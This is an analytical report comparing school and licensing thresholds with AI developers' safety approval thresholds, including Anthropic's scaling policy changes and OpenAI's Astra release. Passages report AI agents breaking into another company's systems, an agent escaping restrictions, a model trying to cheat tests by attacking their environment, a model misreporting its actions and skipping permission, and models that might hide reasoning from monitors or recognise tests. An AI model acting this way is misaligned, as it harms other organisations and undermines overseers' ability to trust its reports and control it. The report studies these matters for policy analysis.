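Costrell cites early evidence from Jonathan Jacobson (1992) on American states that introduced minimum-competency tests for graduation. Scores rose among the weakest fifth of pupils, whom such a basic test was most likely to affect, and fell among the middle three-fifths. Discouragement does not easily explain the fall, since most of those pupils could presumably pass. Another possible reason, which Betts and Costrell raise in a related discussion, is that schools may take teachers and time away from other pupils to help those at risk of failing. An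 AI developer could similarly move its evaluators from risks that the regulator does not test to those it does.

The clearest sign of pupils giving up comes from course requirements. Dean Lillard and Philip DeCicca compared American states that raised the number of courses required for graduation with those that didn't. Betts and Grogger report that dropout rates fell less in the states that raised their requirements, though the effect was moderate. Extra courses take time even for pupils who find them easy, so they may discourage people in a way that a harder exam would not. A regulator that asks for more documents puts the same sort of burden on a safe developer.

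The value of passing also depends on who sets the standard. Costrell finds that local authorities choose lower standards than a central one would, because a district doesn't get the full benefit of its own high standards. High standards also deter more pupils when districts set them separately. If employers can't tell a demanding district's diploma from an easier district's, pupils in the demanding district do extra work for the same reward. National AI regulators could face the same problem if customers treated approvals from all countries as equally good.

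### Tests for teachers and dentists

Licensing tests can drive away good applicants as well as weak ones. *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2008) compared American states that required new teachers to pass a test with states that did not. Teachers' wages were higher in the states with tests, which suggests that fewer people were willing or able to teach, but teachers' educational backgrounds were no better. A test keeps out people who would fail it, but the time and money it takes can also deter able graduates, who have other jobs to choose from.

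Stricter licensing did not seem to improve results for dentists' patients either. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) examined the teeth of new US Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with stricter dental licensing had no healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than North Carolina's change of scale, because states that license strictly may differ in other ways, and a teacher's education is a rough guide to how well they teach. But they are a reason to doubt that the applicants who leave are always the worst. A cautious AI developer with other profitable software might withdraw before a reckless one that depends entirely on its next model.

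### Cashiers and managers who expect less of them

In Coate and Loury's model, low expectations discourage investment by making the standard harder to meet. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) found a more direct effect, in which a manager's attitude changed how well people worked that same day. They studied 204 newly hired cashiers in 34 French supermarkets and counted the roughly 28% with North African or sub-Saharan African names as minority workers.

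A computer program set the cashiers' shifts, so they worked with different managers on different days without choosing them. The managers later took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and names. Glover and colleagues counted managers as biased if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with words for bad employees, such as "incompetent". They then compared how minority cashiers' work changed under more biased managers with how other cashiers' work changed. This comparison accounts for the possibility that biased managers are worse at managing everyone.

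| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Change for minority cashiers, relative to others, when the manager is one standard deviation more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of working days | 1 percentage point higher |
| Time at work | Almost exactly as scheduled | About 3.3 minutes a day less |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 29 seconds | 1.2 seconds longer |

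On average, minority cashiers did about as well as the others. On the rare days with unbiased managers, they served about 9% more customers than the others. Glover and colleagues think the company had set a higher hiring standard for minority workers because it expected less from them, and that biased managers then cancelled out the benefit of that higher standard. The company would have seen equal average performance and had no reason to suspect a problem.

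Glover and colleagues surveyed former cashiers by telephone to find out why performance fell. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tills or break times. Biased managers even gave them less cleaning to do. But minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items a minute when working with managers they later remembered. Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably spent less time with minority cashiers, who then made less effort.

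The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Only half of the former cashiers answered the survey, and the difference in whether they remembered managers was 1.5 percentage points, which was of borderline statistical significance. The managers took the test an average of 17 months after the shifts, so bad experiences with minority workers could also have caused some of the bias, although Glover and colleagues think this unlikely.

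The study does not test whether low expectations stop people from acquiring skills, which is the central claim of Coate and Loury's model. A cashier has the same skills on Monday with one manager as on Tuesday with another, so any difference in performance between the two days must have another cause. For an AI regulator, the closest parallel is a reviewer who answers fewer of a developer's questions because they expect little of it. The developer might then submit weaker evidence under the same threshold. But a company with its own safety team depends much less on a reviewer's attention than a new cashier does on a manager's, so the effect would probably be smaller.

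### From thousands of pupils to a few developers

AI developers probably also respond according to their distance from the threshold, since this requires only that some can meet it at lower cost than others and that each compares the cost with the reward. The average effects are much less useful for predicting what developers will do, because a gain of half a school year is an average over many children at different distances from a better grade, whereas a regulator may deal with only five frontier developers.

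Suppose five developers would spend at most $20 million, $40 million, $60 million, $80 million and $100 million, respectively, on evidence to get a model approved. As in Costrell's model, each spends exactly what the regulator requires or nothing.

| Required spending per developer | Developers that apply | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 4 | $160 million |
| $60 million | 3 | $180 million |
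| $65 million | 2 | $130 million |
| $80 million | 2 | $160 million |
| $100 million | 1 | $100 million |

Raising the requirement from $60 million to $65 million cuts total spending by more than a quarter, but raising it further to $80 million recovers most of the loss. These jumps would average out into a smooth curve if there were thousands of developers rather than five. With so few, the regulator needs to know roughly how much each one would be willing to spend, which can't be estimated from an average response among schools.

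A school has failed if a pupil drops out and stops learning, but an AI regulator may be glad to lose a developer that can't show its system is safe, as long as the developer doesn't use the system internally or release it in another country. The dropout studies are therefore useful evidence that a higher standard drives some people away, but they don't show whether that is a problem for an AI regulator.

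Betts and Costrell suggest offering several credentials instead of a single diploma, so that pupils who can't reach the highest standard still have something to work for. An AI regulator could similarly require $80 million of evidence for full release and $40 million for release to a limited number of customers. In the example, two developers would then spend $80 million each and two $40 million each, or $240 million in total. This assumes limited release is valuable enough to attract the weaker pair but not so valuable that the stronger pair settles for it.

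More levels can also reduce effort if the developers are very similar. Costrell finds that when pupils are nearly identical, a single pass mark makes them learn more than they would if employers could see exactly how much each pupil knew. If all five developers were willing to spend about $80 million, a regulator that offered limited release for half that amount might get less evidence than one that required $80 million from each.

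## What AI developers have done when the bar moved

Frontier AI developers have set most of their own approval thresholds, while governments have so far asked them mainly for documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and others publish frameworks that list the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Each developer both gathers the evidence and judges whether it is good enough, and can lower the threshold if meeting it costs too much.

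Under these frameworks, requirements rise with a model's capability, so a developer can face a stricter threshold even if the rules don't change. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 but did not place a model at the top level for cyberattacks until September 2026.

| Case | Who set the bar | Approval or disclosure | Change | Evidence that followed | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
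| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Anthropic | Approval | Stricter | Filters for dangerous requests, a public report, biology trials | Models knew more biology |
| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Anthropic | Mostly disclosure | Looser for future models | Regular risk reports, public safety goals | California's disclosure law had just taken effect |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level, August 2026 | OpenAI | Approval | Stricter | New cyber and misbehaviour tests, more monitoring | OpenAI's agents had broken into another company |
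| OpenAI's safety cases for training, September 2026 | OpenAI | Approval | Stricter | Safety documents and reviews at each stage | Another agent had escaped its restrictions |
| California, New York and EU rules | Governments | Disclosure | Stricter | Published frameworks | Developers already did much of what the rules require |

In all three approval cases, the developer decided whether its own model could proceed. The US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, but the immediate obstacle was verifying users' nationality rather than safety evidence. Fast Company Middle East reports that the order concerned access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

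### A standard Anthropic could reach

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing a catastrophe unless the company had adequate safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3, which dealt mainly with people of modest means and expertise who might want help with chemical or biological weapons.

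To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, AI systems that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy's next version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that researchers prioritized these classifiers largely because of the policy. He believes that Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

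Besides better classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into its products without making those products too slow or expensive. It needed other staff to handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partners serving the models followed the same rules. These people had different managers and other priorities. According to Karnofsky, everyone knew from the policy that the company's leaders wanted this done, and the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the work.

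Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it thought it met the standard. When staff later proposed changing a safeguard, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

At Anthropic, the threshold apparently also helped a large organisation act on a goal that only some of its staff would otherwise have pursued. The economic models in the earlier sections leave this effect out because they treat a developer as a single decision-maker that compares costs with rewards.

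ASL-3 had a more mixed effect on security. Anthropic strengthened its security work and concentrated on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protection against theft by sophisticated employees with access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and Anthropic could probably have met that lower standard without the data limits.

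### A standard out of reach

Anthropic left the next two levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, largely undefined. Staff generally understood that these levels would require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or releasing models only in very limited settings. The research institute RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

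He writes that the urgency behind ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to running a 5-kilometre race, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. The pupils Costrell describes similarly work hard for a standard they can reach and give up on one they can't.

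The distant threshold also gave Anthropic a reason to read the evidence favorably, because its own policy would require a pause or slowdown if it declared that a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that the company's models had not crossed it, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Suppose that 50 of 100 models have crossed a line and that evaluators classify 90% of each group correctly. They place 50 models below the line, and 45 of those are really below it, so a finding that a model is below the line is right 90% of the time. If pressure from a stricter consequence leads the evaluators to place 20 of the more dangerous models below the line instead of 5, that finding is right only 69% of the time, which makes it weaker evidence even though the test hasn't changed.

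Karnofsky's account is the most direct evidence that an AI developer worked harder towards a threshold it could reach than towards one it couldn't. But he works for Anthropic and was defending a change he had pushed for. The two standards also differed in the kind of work they required, not only in difficulty. Whatever the threshold, an AI company is well placed to filter dangerous answers but badly placed to resist foreign intelligence services.

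Anthropic's rivals are not a good comparison either. Some of them also built classifiers against biological weapons, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, so nobody knows what they would have built without one.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought that would undermine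 the policy's purpose.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but turned protection against state-backed theft into an industry-wide recommendation. It would adopt the stronger measures only if other companies did or if it had a clear lead.

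The old policy also required Anthropic to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level before going ahead with a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The company no longer promises to do so. It recommends that all developers produce a "strong argument", but only when a model reaches a much higher level of research ability.

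In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that could add significant risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work, such as automated testing that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic grades its own progress towards these goals, which it does not treat as binding.

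A lower approval threshold led to more published evidence, but of a different kind. The affirmative case had to show that the risk was acceptable, while a Risk Report only has to describe it. Karnofsky thinks this makes honesty easier, because no conclusion automatically forces the company to stop. By the same logic, the company has less reason to reduce the risks it reports.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. They would have liked a minimum budget or number of staff for the roadmap. But they came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

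In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but says he always expected the policy to change. The old version already had an escape clause in case a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many observers now expect only safety efforts that don't interfere much with business.

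In Coate and Loury's model, a regulator gains by committing to a threshold because applicants respond to the threshold they expect. Staff are unlikely to keep expecting a threshold their employer can rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

It is also unclear how much of the new disclosure came from the new policy. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. Williams and Freund note that Risk Reports contain broadly the same information as the quarterly reports this law requires and the safety reports under the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic might therefore have written down much of this information even if it had kept the old policy.

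### OpenAI and Astra

While Anthropic loosened its commitments, OpenAI's became harder to meet. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

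But OpenAI had another reason to be careful. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down.

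Some of the new safeguards can be traced to the threshold. OpenAI already required automated monitoring when it trained or tested a model with tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. On 7 August, after deciding that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security level to all work with the model. The incident may have made OpenAI more willing to take these steps, but the Critical level determined which model they applied to.

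OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. Staff are expected to stop the work if a suspicious action sets off the most serious kind of alarm and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports two comparisons of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs, and Astra never tried.

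The improvement looks large but is uncertain. If Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of harmful requests, ten independent attempts have about a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI has other systems that screen requests, so the real chance should be lower. The zero is also hard to judge without the number of runs. If a model behaves well in all of n runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, or 3% after 100 runs. This assumes that the model did not recognise the test.

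OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough and released Astra in September, but limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The limited access is a version of the tiered approval that Betts and Costrell suggested for schools. It let OpenAI sell the model without first showing that everyone could safely use all of it.

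The Astra case shows that a developer will invest in evidence and accept a delay of several weeks when it can meet the threshold. We can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done if the evidence had to satisfy someone outside the company.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before continuing a task. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base, so it has probably not lost most of what it spent.

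OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said on television that cancelling it was part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Both explanations could be true, since an assistant that misleads its users is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that a safety threshold changed OpenAI's behaviour.

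### Safety cases before training

A release threshold does not cover what models do during training or testing, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

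OpenAI aspires to make these documents full safety cases, but admits that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each level of AI capability brings new complexity. By November it reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from isolated research to internal use, and again before it moved to outside users. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases.

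Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the argument in a safety case should also be "defensible", and they describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". A reader can't tell whether an argument is defensible until someone with a reason to attack it has tried. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

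While its largest run was on hold in August, OpenAI trained smaller models to see how they behaved. This resembles the trial release that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, but in their proposal the regulator sets the trial's size and judges the results.

### Laws that ask for documents

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for complying with the AI Act all deal with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, but none of them requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, fine them and, in serious cases, order them to withdraw a model, but it has to act after the release.

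AI developers have published documents in response to the laws. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules, and said that some of its internal practices went beyond current legal requirements. The framework covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight. Anthropic has a similar compliance document.

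If a developer already does more than a law requires, the law may produce paperwork without any new tests. Tsoy's model predicts the same for a safety floor that the market already meets. The documents can still be useful because outsiders can use them to compare companies and notice when one drops a practice.

Legislators also tend to copy what developers are doing. Karnofsky writes that it is much easier for regulation to require practices that AI companies already follow than practices that nobody follows. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, and note that these frameworks served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. Compliance could therefore look excellent even if the laws changed nothing. A company that voluntarily writes a good framework may also influence the rules its rivals will face.

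### Why a fixed bar gets harder to clear

A threshold can take more work to meet even if its wording stays the same, because developers need new tests once models outgrow the old ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test couldn't show how much more Astra could do. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

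Anthropic has a similar problem with biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

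OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work for long periods misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. Persistence gives a model more chances to take an unwanted action. OpenAI argues that a test should run for as long as the model does in real use, which makes each run more expensive.

If a regulator wants 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one run in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 runs without a failure, by the 3/n rule. Those runs cost $3,000 at 10 cents each, but $1.5 million if each one takes an agent several hours and costs $50. If one run fails, the developer has to start again with a larger sample.

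Developers also rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. A monitor can catch a model that writes down a plan to cheat much more easily than one that leaves the plan out. OpenAI calls the ease of catching such behaviour monitorability, and checks it during training and before release. If future models write down less of their reasoning, a clean monitoring report will be weaker evidence of safety. Test results will also be weaker evidence if models learn to recognise tests. An unsafe model that always behaves well under test passes as often as a safe one, so a pass doesn't help distinguish them, however many tests the developer runs.

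Costs like these can push a developer out even if the rules don't change. In the earlier example where applicants chose how many tests to run, the weak applicant ran 369 tests at the 5% threshold and made only $4 million in profit. If the cost of a test rose by more than about 12%, that applicant would withdraw. The regulator would see one fewer application and might not realise that its threshold had, in effect, become stricter.

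### Why it may get cheaper

AI could also reduce the cost of meeting a threshold. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to run safety tests, compile the results into reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They share this expectation although they generally disagree with each other about how strictly governments should regulate AI.

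O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the costs of changing the product itself. Product changes can be expensive. In nuclear power, for example, quality requirements add 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel, by one estimate. The legal scholar Paul Ohm expects AI to bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier think more of the cost will remain.

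OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models trying to break out of their test environments, which helps it find weaknesses before other models do. Automated systems also do much of its monitoring. Automation takes additional computing power, however, as the 20% overhead shows.

Cheaper tests could greatly increase the amount of evidence. In the earlier example, each test cost $100,000 and the weak applicant withdrew at the 1% threshold, leaving 322 tests in total. If automation cut the cost to $60,000, the weak applicant would return and run about 820 tests, and the strong one would run about 380. The total would rise to about 1,200 tests, and spending would rise from $32 million to $72 million.

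This assumes that an automated test is as informative as the one it replaces. If a developer uses its own model to test a similar model, the test may miss flaws that both models share. Cheap tests are also easier for developers to repeat until their system passes, and they deter fewer developers of unsafe systems. O'Keefe and Frazier want regulators to automate their oversight too, which might help them catch selective reporting.

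They also propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI has reduced the cost of complying below a set amount. Suppose the limit is $5 million and compliance costs $10 million today, including $7 million for work that AI could do. If AI does that work for a tenth of the price, the total falls to $3.7 million and the rule takes effect. If AI only halves the price, the total is $6.5 million and the rule does not yet take effect.

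Delaying a rule until automated tools make compliance affordable protects small developers. But because the timing depends on the cost of compliance rather than the danger, a model could become dangerous before the rule takes effect. A developer that wanted to delay the rule would also have less reason to build the tools.

### Incidents, customers and growing capability

The spending on safety evidence in 2025 and 2026 may have had causes other than approval thresholds. For OpenAI, the most convincing alternative is that it was responding to incidents. When its long-running model misbehaved, the company paused internal access and, according to the same July 2026 post, built new tests from the failures. Models that did better on those tests then behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI built the tests because existing evaluations had missed the problem, not because it needed them to meet a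 published standard.

The incident explanation fits Anthropic's work on ASL-3 less well. A published requirement led Anthropic to activate that standard when the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Customers could also pay for safety. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) gives the example of Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and built a reputation for safety. Ford had offered seat belts for an extra $9 three years earlier and gained no competitive advantage. Arbel proposes tax credits, preferential treatment in government purchasing and public awards to make safety more profitable for AI developers. These proposals suggest that customers don't already pay for all the safety society needs.

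He also describes how OpenAI once promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, then gave it only 1% to 2%. This casts doubt on Karnofsky's view that the fear of embarrassment will make Anthropic pursue its new, non-binding goals, since a public promise evidently doesn't always change how a company allocates its resources. Anthropic's promise to grade its progress openly may make failure more visible, but it adds little penalty for failing.

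The effect of the thresholds is hardest to separate from that of growing capability, because more capable models trigger stricter requirements. A developer might have added the same safeguards to a model like Astra without any framework. Developers also prepare in advance. OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity, one step below Critical. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, so comparing its spending just before and just after that date would miss the work it had already done.

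By the end of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI also proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards worked, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org. The first check would concern monitorability, but the proposal did not specify the exact threshold or how to pass. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause for the same reason.

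A common bar might solve that problem, but if every developer faced it on the same day, the effect of strictness would be harder to measure. The standards body could help by tightening its requirements for one risk at a time. If it raised the bar for cyberattacks one year and for biological weapons the next, researchers could compare how much evidence the same companies gathered on each.
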